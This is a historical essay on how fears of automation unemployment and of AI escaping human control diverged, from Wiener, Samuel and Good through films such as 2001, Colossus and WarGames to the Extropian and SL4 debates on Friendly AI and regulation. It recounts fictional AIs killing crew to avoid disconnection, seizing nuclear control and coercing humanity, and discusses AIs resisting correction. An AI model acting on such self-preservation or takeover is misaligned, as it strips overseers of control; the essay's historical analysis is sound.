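The laws fail in that same story. Two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to keep their base from overheating. They give the order casually, so the second law pulls Speedy only weakly towards the selenium pool. Speedy is expensive, so its makers have strengthened the third law. The area near the pool is dangerous, and at a certain distance from it the two laws balance. Speedy circles the pool at that distance for hours, babbling. One of the men finally walks out into the deadly heat, so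 that the first law overrides the other two and the robot comes to save him.

Nobody in "Runaround" is hostile, and the robot obeys every law. The philosopher Laszlo Versenyi raised a deeper objection in 1974, in a passage that a reader posted under Muehlhauser's timeline. He argued that a robot can obey a law against harm only if it knows what is good and bad for people in every conceivable situation, which would take almost infinite knowledge. Jack Williamson had already built a story on this problem in *With Folded Hands* (1947), where machines ordered to guard people from harm interfere in everything people do and lobotomise those who resist.

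### Wiener's fast machine

Norbert Wiener feared both unemployment and loss of control, but he came to write about them separately. His 1960 article in *Science* has "automation" in its title but never discusses unemployment.

The argument starts with learning. A simple game-playing program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors like pieces won and freedom to move. A learning program also reviews past games to work out which weights would have won more of them. Wiener reported that the checkers programs that beat their programmer had needed 10 to 20 hours of this. The programmer knows how the weights change but no longer knows the purpose of a particular move. In principle he could work it out, but the machine may finish before he does.

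An off switch does not solve this, because the operator must also know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but can't stand up because he gets no information from them about where his legs are.

The second half of Wiener's argument concerns the machine's instructions, since its speed would matter less if it were doing the right thing. If people cannot interfere once a machine has started, he wrote, they must be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The worst case was war, where a machine would have to learn from war games because enough real nuclear wars to train it would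 probably leave no one alive. The scoring rules of those games might leave out the country's survival.

In Wiener's 1949 letter to the car workers' union, machines did what their owners wanted and the workers suffered. In the bottle factory, the owner suffers because the machine does what he told it to do. The culprit and the victim are different, but the machinery is much the same and has no will or malice in either case.

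Wiener blurred this point by comparing machines to slaves. People want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He argued that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters, and that better machines would bring closer the takeover that the novelist Samuel Butler had imagined in the nineteenth century. The comparison makes it sound as if machines would have ideas of their own, which made Wiener's argument easy for his critics to attack.

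### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written such a checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces only what people have put into it. In his view, its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under rules the programmer chose. He said that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will is also an illusion.

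Samuel's argument answers the slavery comparison well but the bottle factory example poorly. Overproduction is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, since it follows from the order to maximise output, but the factory owner included it without noticing. Samuel showed where a machine's goals come from, whereas Wiener worried that people are bad at stating goals and slow to notice the results.

*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), published in *Fortune*, reported a second argument from Samuel. He expected programs that would rewrite their own rules and machines that would design more powerful machines. But people would have to show them how, which would require understanding more than the machines did, so humans would remain dominant. His own checkers program complicates this argument, because it beat him. He explained that it won through memory, accuracy and speed, applied to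 a method he understood, which is a fair account of checkers in 1964. Since then, engineers have trained programs that defeat every human player at chess and Go with moves the engineers often can't explain.

Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified, and described the later Wiener as having an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. Samuel was commenting on a calmer paper from 1952, in which Wiener had rejected the idea of the machine as a genie eight years before Samuel did. He quoted Wiener's statement that the danger of machines was not "an independent will" but human stupidity in material form.

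### IBM and the "quick moron"

Samuel worked for IBM, which had a commercial interest in his conclusion. The often repeated claim that IBM calmed a frightened public by saying that computers only follow orders has become exaggerated over time. *Old Hephaestus Had A Bot, A.I.A.I.O* (Rozek, 2014), a column for IBM users, gives a dramatic version. In this version, scientists at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, announced that machines would do any human work within 20 years. Orders for the IBM 701 computer then dried up, and IBM suspended its AI research and sent out its salesmen with a soothing slogan.

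The dates don't fit this account. IBM made only 19 of the 701 machines and had announced their successor in 1954. The 20-year forecast comes from Herbert Simon's 1965 book, in which he also told readers not to worry about jobs. Samuel was still advising IBM's director of research in 1964, so the company had not dropped the subject completely.

Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think* gives a more careful version, which *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from the Taiwanese university NCCU, quotes at length. Shareholders asked IBM's president why the company was wasting money on games. Sales executives worried that customers would find the machines too threatening to buy, and decided on a hard-sell campaign that presented the computer as a "quick moron". The idea that a machine does only what people tell it to do, which the mathematician Ada Lovelace had put forward more than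 a century earlier, became a popular slogan.

Historians have found firmer evidence of a publicity campaign than of lost sales. In 2000 Charles Yood, a doctoral student in history, found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases in IBM's archives. According to Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, he concluded that the business-machine industry had run a full-scale campaign, including testimony to Congress, against the image of the electronic brain as a destroyer of jobs. Ensmenger (2010), in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, dates IBM's efforts to reassure the public from the early 1950s and includes the film comedy *Desk Set* (1957) among them. IBM lent the equipment and trained people to run it. Katharine Hepburn plays a librarian who suspects that an efficiency expert's computer will replace her staff. The computer confuses Corfu with "Curfew", and another one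 dismisses the whole company by mistake, but everyone keeps their job. Ensmenger points out that the payroll department also got a computer, and that the audience never learns what happened to the clerks.

Following orders perfectly makes a machine more useful for doing a payroll clerk's job, so the slogan "It only follows orders" did not answer the fear of losing jobs. There was some separate evidence to support the reassurance on jobs. Yood cites a government study of 20 companies in 1961, in which a large computer affected 2,800 employees and only nine lost their jobs. He adds that companies also relied on women leaving when they married or became pregnant. The slogan was a better answer to people who thought that a machine might want something. It therefore helped to define the fear of losing control as a fear that machines had a will of their own, which IBM could easily deny, instead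 of a fear that people would give them bad instructions, which it could not.

It would be unfair to treat Samuel's views as sales talk, since he repeated them after leaving IBM. But in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) also assured social scientists that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and with him in that role IBM could pursue both science and publicity.

### Why the two fears separated

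By October 1964, the question of whether computers would take jobs had largely separated from the question of who would control decisions, with economists answering the first and computer scientists the second. That month, the business journalist Burck listed three fears about computers: they might cause intolerable unemployment, they might become so intelligent that people would be humiliatingly inferior, or they might tempt people to hand over decisions, including moral ones, that people ought to make themselves. He dismissed the first in a few lines as something that "offbeat groups" like the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution believed. He spent a long article on the other two, drawing on the views of AI researchers.

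The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Burck that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. He was worried because they did not. A human decision maker is supposed to do the right thing when something unexpected happens, he said, while a computer could be relied on only in situations its programmer had foreseen. Wiener's warning made the same point through a comparison with slaves, but films were about to show audiences nearly the opposite.

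Nuclear weapons also separated fears about the speed of machines from fears about wages. Hong (2004) argues in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that the bomb affected how people felt about machines more strongly than any other military technology. A president had two or three hours to call off an attack by bombers, but only minutes to decide whether to launch missiles, which could not be called back. Missiles were the clearest example yet of Wiener's argument about speed. In the novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), a small burnt-out electrical part eventually leads to a hydrogen bomb being dropped on Moscow. Residents of Pomona, California, whose automatic garage doors opened during nearby missile tests, wondered whether the doors might in turn launch the missiles.

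The job-loss story depended on what computers could actually do. In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, Garvey (2018) argues that AI's founders had encouraged it with their forecasts, such as Simon and Allen Newell's prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. More than 800 publications dealt with the effects of automation between 1956 and 1963. By the late 1960s the promised machines had not appeared, and Garvey thinks the fear faded for that reason. Falling unemployment surely mattered at least as much. The story of a future machine that takes over the world could survive a decade of disappointing computers, because nobody expected to encounter such a machine in their own workplace.

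Some critics refused to separate the replacement of workers from the loss of human control. The historian Lewis Mumford thought that large technical systems escaped control by replacing workers. He wrote in 1964 that such systems had always had one serious weakness, their dependence on people who might disobey, and that automation removed it. In Hong's account, Mumford's "megamachine" included the bureaucracy as well as the equipment, and he feared that even its managers would lose control of it. His idea is close to Čapek's, but a bureaucracy is hard to turn into a film character.

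### Good's explosion and HAL

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the argument that AI safety would later treat as fundamental. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good argued that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

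The step from "better" to "explosion" needs an extra assumption. Suppose the first redesign improves the machine by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but together they make the machine only about 21% better than the original. For an explosion, each gain must make the next one roughly as easy or easier. Good gave reasons to expect rapid progress, but his definition alone does not guarantee it.

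In a 1959 lecture at IBM, I. J. Good had already used the word "explosion." He remarked that people would no longer have to work, but jobs had become a minor point, and he went straight on to whether the outcome would be utopia or extermination. He thought that would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good also acknowledged fiction more clearly than most founders of these ideas. After adding the condition that the machine be docile, he remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". This is strong evidence that Good knew the rogue-machine story and thought it contained something his colleagues had missed, but it doesn't show that he got the idea of an intelligence explosion from a novel.

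Researchers also influenced film, though less than some accounts suggest. Stanley Kubrick consulted Good for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, and a 1966 photograph shows Good on the set. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name credits Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky with the discovery that made its computer, HAL, possible. An article reproduced on Longterm Wiki claims that HAL was mainly Good's work and owed little to Kubrick or Clarke. That is hard to believe, because Abrams, a film scholar, finds that Kubrick spent more care on HAL than on the human characters, and cites a February 1966 screenplay draft about the computer. Good's main argument is also missing from the film, in which HAL never designs a better machine.

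### What the films kept

HAL runs a spaceship, makes an error, learns that the crew plan to disconnect it, and kills all but one of them. In Clarke's novel, the cause is a bad instruction. HAL's makers built it to report information accurately, but officials then ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew, a problem Wiener would have recognised. The film only hints at this explanation, and viewers remember a calm voice that refuses to open a door, as Kubrick intended. In a passage Abrams quotes, Kubrick wrote that HAL was "not just a machine" but a conscious being that could feel pain and pleasure.

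IBM had spent more than a decade telling the public that computers were obedient when it helped with *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Stanley Kubrick worried that the film's murderous computer would offend the company. BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'* reproduces his memo of August 1966, in which he asked whether IBM knew that a main theme was "a psychotic computer". According to Gizmodo's *Stanley Kubrick worried the psychotic HAL 9000 would offend IBM*, the company did not mind so long as the credits listed it as one adviser among many and nobody associated it with equipment failure.

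*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is closer to Wiener's warning. American scientists give a computer control of the country's nuclear missiles so that it will prevent war. It finds a Soviet counterpart, joins forces with it, and achieves its purpose exactly as stated by threatening to destroy cities unless everyone obeys. But the film also increasingly portrays the computer as a tyrant that speaks, spies on its inventor and promises that humanity will learn to love it.

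*The Terminator* (1984) keeps very little of the original mistake. A defence computer called Skynet decides within moments that all humans are its enemy and starts a nuclear war. Years later, it sends a machine back in time to kill the mother of the man who will defeat it. The film explains this in a few lines of dialogue and spends most of its running time on a chase.

Across these three films, the danger moved from the machine's instructions to its own will, and wages and ownership dropped out of the story, except for government ownership of missiles. Not all science fiction films dropped these subjects. In *Blade Runner* (1982), a corporation sells artificial people as slave labour, and they rebel for much the same reasons as Čapek's robots. But *Blade Runner* did badly in cinemas at first, while the Terminator became the standard picture of dangerous AI. When a reader suggested adding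 *The Terminator* to the LessWrong timeline because most people think of it when AI risk comes up, Muehlhauser declined, saying it had introduced no important new ideas. He had included the 1966 novel *Colossus* for its arms race between two powers building intelligent computers. He also said he had found no good ideas in the older literature that he hadn't already met elsewhere. The timeline is therefore good evidence of which stories people in AI safety later accepted as forerunners, but it is poor evidence that those stories shaped the field.

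Journalists also picked up the habit of treating machines as if they had wills of their own. Time's 1982 essay *The Mind in the Machine* opens with a factory robot that had crushed a man to death in Japan the year before. Rather than ask who was responsible for the safety fence, the essayist used the death to introduce the old fear that machines threaten human pre-eminence, then moved on to Butler, Čapek and Asimov.

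### WarGames in Washington

In *WarGames*, released on 3 June 1983, the military puts a computer in charge of missile launches after too many officers fail to turn their keys in a drill, replacing the kind of disobedient humans Mumford wrote about. A teenager with a modem breaks into the computer, thinking it belongs to a games company, and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer can't tell the game from reality and tries to win it with real missiles. The boy stops it by having it play tic-tac-toe against itself until it learns that some games have no winner.

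The computer in *WarGames* (1983) pursues a badly chosen goal faster than anyone can stop it, without any hostile will. The film features both tic-tac-toe and simulated nuclear war, as did Wiener's 1960 article. The article used tic-tac-toe as its example of a fully solved game, a few paragraphs before describing a machine that learns nuclear war by playing war games. This similarity does not show that the screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had read Wiener.

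Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war, gives the best-known account of what happened next. President Reagan watched the film at Camp David the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about missiles and arms control, he retold the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could really happen. A week later Vessey reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting government computers.

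Reagan's question probably moved computer security up the government's agenda, but it is much less likely that the directive depended on it. The directive came fifteen months after the screening, and other causes were at work. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned about remote access to shared military computers in 1967, and Lasker and Parkes had consulted him for the film, so it brought the president a warning that an expert had already given. In the summer of 1983 the FBI also caught a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had entered computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and a New York cancer hospital.

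Members of Congress also watched a clip of the film at a hearing that September, and a 1984 House report on computer crime called its portrayal of automatic dialling realistic. In 1987 Congress partly reversed the directive and gave oversight of civilian computers to the National Bureau of Standards, because members objected to a spy agency doing that job.

*WarGames* is probably the best-documented case of a computer film reaching a president, but officials responded to its teenage hacker rather than its rogue machine. The directive and the crime report both concern people who break into computers, and neither deals with a machine that misunderstands its purpose, which is what nearly ends the world in the film.

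### Hopes, fears and who is in control

Readers of science fiction had long sorted its machines into types. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, an early survey from Ithaca College, put "domination of man by machines" first and traced it to Butler's *Erewhon* (1872). A larger study by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), examined about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes, each with a fear attached. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for freedom from work, but fear becoming useless. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will stop needing one another. They hope for power over their enemies, but fear that the machines will turn on them.

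Job loss and revolt are two of four recurring fears, and neither has replaced the other. Cave and Dihal argue that whether a hope becomes a fear depends on human control of the machines. The works they studied come mostly from the English-speaking West, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter*, a report produced with Cave, Dihal and others. It found that popular portrayals usually show AI as machines with human bodies and lean towards either utopia or disaster. It raised the concern that such stories could misdirect public debate towards unlikely dangers and away from systems already in use. The concern is reasonable, but a study of stories can't show how far this has happened.

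*Scary Robots* (2019) provides slightly more direct evidence. Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan described the four hopes and four fears to 1,078 people in Britain. Only two of the eight descriptions, easier lives and longer lives, produced more excitement than concern. The survey cannot separate the effect of films from that of news or ordinary caution. Respondents also felt that they had no influence over how AI would develop, and many mentioned the power of companies and governments when explaining why.

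## Online forums from 1996 to 2005: robots that take jobs and AI that escapes control

In the late 1990s, people often argued about intelligent machines on mailing lists, which copied each member's email to all the others. One of these lists belonged to the Extropians, a small movement that hoped technology would free people from ageing, death and other human limits. *Extropians*, an index to part of the list's archive, covers 1,633 messages on subjects such as nanotechnology, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and the 1999 Darwin Awards.

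Eliezer Yudkowsky was active on the list by November 1996, when he was 17. After someone praised nanotechnology in an interview with *Fortune*, several Extropians talked about getting in touch, but nobody did, so Yudkowsky wrote a letter himself (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Nanotechnology*). He then suggested that the list draft a standard introduction to the Singularity, the point at which machines smarter than people start to change the world faster than people can follow. He thought this idea would spread faster than Extropian culture as a whole.

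Hal Finney (1996), in *Extropian Form Letter*, replied that Vernor Vinge had invented the term in his novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Vinge had used it in a magazine essay three years earlier. Science fiction clearly reached this forum, but its members took the idea of runaway intelligence from Vinge and had little interest in robots that revolt.

### From early retirement to self-improvement

Unemployment also came up on the list, but Yudkowsky discussed it only briefly. In *Futurism not so hard after all?*, from December 1999, he imagined an AI so productive that it might trade a million hours of its own time for one hour of a person's, and asked how many people could retire on that. He then pointed out that an AI able to replace people, especially programmers, could rewrite its own code, "and we all know what happens then".

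If he was right, mass unemployment would be at most a brief stage before something much larger, and there would be little point in planning for it. But a machine could replace drivers or cleaners without being able to program, and a machine that programs well might still not know how to design a better mind. Whether job loss needs its own policy depends on how much time passes between these advances, and many of the disagreements in these archives are ultimately about that.

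The economist Robin Hanson, another regular on the list, spent more time on wages. His paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* separated two effects. When a machine takes over some jobs, it makes people more productive in the jobs that remain, so wages rise. When it can do the remaining jobs too, it competes with people directly, and wages can fall. Hanson expected the first effect to dominate while computers were expensive and did only a few jobs, and thought the second could dominate once they did most jobs. His model took the pace of technical progress as given, so it left out the self-improvement that Yudkowsky cared about.

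### Bill Joy's warning

In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* brought these worries to a much larger audience when it published Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy was the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He traced his unease to a chance meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998. He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species, and he wanted people to give up the most dangerous research, a policy he called relinquishment.

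Joy discussed job loss and loss of control together. He quoted a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the murderer known as the Unabomber, that he had found in a book by Kurzweil. Kaczynski described two futures. In one, people let machines make all the decisions and eventually can't turn them off. In the other, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else to work.

The responses mostly dealt with the first future. Dixon (2000), writing for a local newspaper in Princeton, reported Joy's argument in *Manifest Technology* under the heading "Star Trek or Terminator?". In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, a critic who had worked in AI reprinted the essay and objected that nobody can predict new science. The critic thought that forecasts of new engineering are fairly safe, but that understanding intelligence would take new science. This is a fair objection to anyone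 who gives a date, but it is not reassuring, because something nobody can predict may still be close.

Yudkowsky responded that relinquishment was impossible. Joy kept writing that "we" must give up these technologies, but no "we" existed, he argued, that could make that decision. If the United States stopped, computers would keep getting cheaper until other countries, then small groups, and finally a lone hacker could build an AI. He suggested that anyone who thought the world could give up computing should first try getting it to give up nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses.

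### Creating Friendly AI

By then Yudkowsky had his own institute and his own mailing list, SL4. The name was short for "Shock Level 4", his term for the ideas about the future that newcomers find most shocking. According to *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by a former member, SL4 split off from the Extropians list so that people could discuss those ideas coherently. Its members argued about whether advanced AI would be safe by default. Yudkowsky said it would be dangerous, and that member eventually agreed with him.

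The institute was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2000. It published his first long account of the problem in June 2001. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly AI" to mean advanced AI that benefits people and does not harm them, and split the task of building it into three problems:

- *Content* is getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly.
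- *Acquisition* is building an AI that can learn what is friendly.
- *Structure* is building an AI that wants to learn it.

He thought only the problem of structure was unique to Friendly AI, and he put it at the centre because programmers would almost certainly make mistakes. If they gave an AI a slightly wrong rule, an AI whose goal was the rule itself would have no reason to let anyone correct it, but one that treated the rule as the programmers' best attempt so far to describe what they want would have a reason to look for errors and welcome corrections. He therefore had little use for long lists of prohibitions, and wrote that if an AI stops wanting to be friendly, its makers have already lost.

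He also used the example of a toll bridge to explain why he planned for the most extreme case. A company should assume half the expected traffic when it forecasts the bridge's income, but ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks, when it decides how strong the bridge must be. For Friendly AI, the engineer's caution meant assuming a "hard takeoff", in which an AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks or hours, and assuming that nobody would get a second try.

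He supported this with arithmetic. An AI that controls traffic could endanger a few million people, while a superintelligent one could endanger everyone, then about six billion. A 0.1% chance of a disaster that kills six billion means six million expected deaths, so it should count about as much as a certain traffic disaster. Yudkowsky said he was not a strict utilitarian but thought the point was valid. Anyone who accepts it has a reason to give systems already in use a much lower priority, even if the harm they do is certain. But he had no way to measure the 0.1%, and a figure a thousand times smaller would reverse the ranking.

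### Hollywood as a bad example

Yudkowsky knew the popular stories well and wanted his readers to unlearn them. He called the agents in *The Matrix* and Skynet in the *Terminator* films "Evil Hollywood AI", and he included a short section on movie clichés. He complained that film-makers gave machines human motives. People resent their masters and abuse power because evolution gave them those tendencies, he argued, and an AI would not have them unless someone put them there. He expected disaster to come from error. In one of his examples, someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, and the AI turns the whole Solar System into computers to do it. Norbert Wiener had made much the same point in 1960 using the example of a bottle factory.

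Yudkowsky plainly had Hollywood in mind when he decided what to exclude from his subject, but he also credited fiction with a more positive influence. He wrote that a passage in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, about software people whose right to be left alone is built into their world, had "affected my entire train of thought about the Singularity". Founders rarely acknowledge an influence so directly, but *Diaspora* was specialist fiction with no killer robots, and few people outside science fiction circles had read it.

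He also thought the popular stories would lead to bad laws. Nearly every proposal he had heard involved an "unbreakable" constraint in the style of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which made sense only to someone who saw an AI as an enemy to be restrained. If Congress acted, he expected it to pass something similar.

He had other objections to regulation. He thought the most advanced projects would have the cleverest researchers, who were most likely to get it right, so a review board could help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board. He also thought inspectors could not check the things that mattered most, such as whether the programmers had fooled themselves. He compared this to a law requiring software to be modular (divided into independent parts). Programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular.

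He treated inequality as a problem that a successful design would remove. He answered the worry that the Singularity would benefit only the rich by saying that a superintelligent Friendly AI "doesn't care how many green pieces of paper you own" and could offer every living person an equal share of the Solar System. This follows if the AI is friendly to everyone, but his answer leaves out who would make sure that it was.

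### Hibbard's complaint about politics

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, asked that question on SL4 in May 2003. He also expected machines to surpass people, but he disagreed about who would own them. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that the most powerful AI would run on five-billion-dollar computers belonging to corporations and governments, and that these owners, not the researchers, would choose its values. He expected corporations to choose profit and governments political and military power. He thought the dangerous systems would be those able to form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. He argued that only a strong public movement, backed by a government agency with enforcement powers, could make the owners protect everyone's interests.

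Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day, in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that there was "nothing to fight over" and that people who fought over an AI's values were fighting over who got to commit suicide. He argued that anyone able to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it fair ones, and that without this ability people would destroy the world by accident, whatever values they intended.

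He then specified that he was concerned with AIs that rapidly improve themselves. Computer programs "with major social effects, owned by powerful organizations" that could not do this were "not the kind of AI I worry about", and he might write off disputes about them as "ordinary politics".

This is the clearest case in the archives of someone dividing the subject in two. The programs he set aside are roughly the ones that AI ethics researchers would later study, though AI ethics did not yet exist as a community for him to react to. He didn't deny that these programs could do harm, but he excluded them because of a forecast about how fast AI would improve. That counts against the idea that popular stories were needed to produce the division.

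Hibbard answered in the same thread that an AI built to maximise profit might empower its owners at everyone else's expense. He pointed out that government workers already regulated nuclear power, which was also hard to understand. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher on the list, thought the real disagreement was about speed. There would be time for regulation and peer review if AI improved gradually, but not if it took off suddenly.

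Hibbard accepted that this mattered and said he expected the process to take decades. He also thought science fiction had prepared the public well for the dangers of AI, so people would demand action once machines began to surprise them. This public reaction, which Yudkowsky had worried about, was Hibbard's main hope.

### A challenge to name one law

Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would make things safer. He said nobody who called for regulation had ever managed it. On 29 May Hibbard sent a draft that would require any learning machine capable of more than about 10^15 operations a second to start with human happiness as its only value. Experts on human behaviour would train the machine to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters unless the owner had an inspection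 certificate. Inspectors would join the design teams, and an international body would coordinate the rules, as one already did for nuclear energy.

Yudkowsky objected that such a machine could satisfy its goal by drugging everyone or by filling the world with tiny mannequins that looked happy. It would seem to work until it was powerful enough to do this. Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would learn that happiness comes from things like family, health and freedom. He said that he was moved by the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

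Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange. A machine can understand what people mean by happiness and still pursue whatever its recogniser scores highly, because understanding what people want does not make it the machine's goal. Hibbard made a stronger case about power. Yudkowsky had written that democracy had "no divine right" and that Congress did not understand how little it knew. Hibbard answered that people would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute. In a later note to his critique, he complained of the institute's contempt for the democratic process.

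Three years later, Hibbard (2006) was still asking whether the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, written for a conference at Stanford, he also asked how anyone would enforce the institute's design if that was not the plan.

### Marshall Brain's robotic nation

Two months after Hibbard's critique, a much larger audience was arguing about robots at McDonald's. Marshall Brain had founded HowStuffWorks, a popular website that explained technology. One Sunday in 2003 he took his children to McDonald's, where they ordered from a touch-screen kiosk. He liked the kiosk, but then realised that he had used five automated systems that day, including a cash machine and a self-service checkout, and that each did work people used to be paid for.

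In *Robotic Nation*, Brain forecast that a $1,000 computer would match the processing speed of a human brain by about 2040. He expected that once machines could see well enough to move around a building, they could clean, drive, lay bricks and stock shelves. In 2030, a humanoid robot would cost $10,000, replace three people who each worked six hours a day, and pay for itself in four months. That estimate fits the minimum wage of the time, $5.15 an hour, at which eighteen hours of work a day costs about $11,000 over four months. Brain predicted that more than half of the American workforce would be unemployed by 2055.

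He got to that figure by adding up the jobs robots would take in each industry: 16 million in manufacturing, 15 million in shops and wholesale, 10 million in hotels and restaurants, 6 million in construction and 3 million in transport. That makes 50 million, which is 44% of the 114 million employees he started with, so "more than half" depends on losses he did not count. He thought airline pilots might be the first to lose their jobs, possibly by 2015, but they were not. He was right to expect a great improvement in computer vision within twenty years.

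Brain thought the danger came from American society's reliance on the equation "labor = money". Without work, most people would have nothing to spend, and he expected the government to house them in welfare dormitories.

*Robotic Freedom*, Brain's companion essay, shifted the focus from job loss to inequality and predicted that robots would "turbocharge the concentration of wealth". The richest fifth of American households received 40% of all income in 1960 and about half by 2000. If Wal-Mart replaced a million of its 1.3 million workers with robots, it argued, the money spent on their wages would go to executives and shareholders.

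Brain's remedy was to give every citizen $25,000 a year. His serious suggestions for funding it included taxes on very high incomes and a national fund that would own shares in every company. His less serious ones included advertisements on the backs of banknotes, which he calculated would raise about $25 a person. The full payment would have cost about $7.5 trillion a year, three-quarters of everything the country then produced. In *Robotic Nation FAQ*, Brain replied that the payments could start at $500 and rise over one or two decades while the economy grew. This is plausible if robots can produce much more than people can afford to buy, as Brain forecast, but it would not have worked in the economy of 2003.

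### What 1,457 comments argued about

On 24 July 2003 Slashdot, a technology news site read mostly by programmers and other computer enthusiasts, linked to Brain's forecast. The post, *Will Humanoid Robots Take All the Jobs by 2050?* (2003), drew 1,457 comments. The table sorts 35 of them by main point. All 35 replied directly to the story, and nearly all were posted in the first four hours, so they are not a random sample.

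| Main point | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A joke | 8 | By 2060, robots in India will have taken half of the robots' jobs |
| What society should do, or what happens if it does nothing | 7 | Tax the robots, or shorten the working week |
| The economy will create new jobs | 6 | Nobody in 1900 could have imagined a programmer's job |
| Machines could do much of this work | 6 | Companies need to save money wherever they can |
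| Machines won't be good or cheap enough soon | 4 | Experts have been promising good computer vision for decades |
| People will insist on dealing with people | 4 | Passengers will want a human pilot in an emergency |

Excluding jokes, 14 commenters doubted the forecast, and 13 accepted much of it or discussed its consequences. The most careful doubter described a machine that makes sweaters for a third of the old price. The people who used to sew them lose their jobs, but buyers have money left over for a television or a visit to a psychiatrist, and those businesses hire. The commenter concluded that mechanisation never permanently increases unemployment. Another reader had already found the weak point in this kind of argument, replying to someone who expected the robot industry to create millions of jobs, "Why not just make robots that work in the robot factory?"

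Brain made the same reply at greater length. He argued that earlier machines were tools that people had to operate, while the new ones would amount to a "second intelligent species" that competed with people for every job, old or new. If so, the sweater example fails, because robots would also make the televisions. Hanson's distinction applies here, since the commenter was describing machines that do some jobs and Brain was describing machines that do nearly all of them.

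Slashdot's readers also had more immediate worries. One had lost three jobs to cheaper workers in India. Another had moved to Alabama in 1963 and watched machines replace almost all the people who picked cotton there. This reader wrote that younger people had found other work, but many older ones never adapted, and their families still lived in public housing. The federal commission of 1966 had described the same loss of farm work among Black families, but the commenter did not mention race.

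The rogue-machine story appeared in the same discussion, mostly as a joke about welcoming "our new robot masters". A few people took it seriously. When someone said that the world of *The Matrix* "just isn't reality" because inventions had never displaced humanity, one reader replied that no civilisation had yet been able to build anything that could. Another predicted a singularity within fifty years. Brain himself expected a second intelligent species, but he feared it because it would work for lower pay than humans.

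### Hughes, Hanson and the memorandum of 1964

James Hughes explicitly connected Brain's forecast to the automation scare of the 1960s, bringing that earlier story of job loss to the forums. He taught health policy at a college in Connecticut and ran the World Transhumanist Association, whose members wanted to use technology to improve human bodies and minds. *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future* (Hughes, 2003), published on 22 September 2003, opens with the Triple Revolution memorandum, the 1964 appeal for a guaranteed income, which a distant cousin of Hughes had signed.

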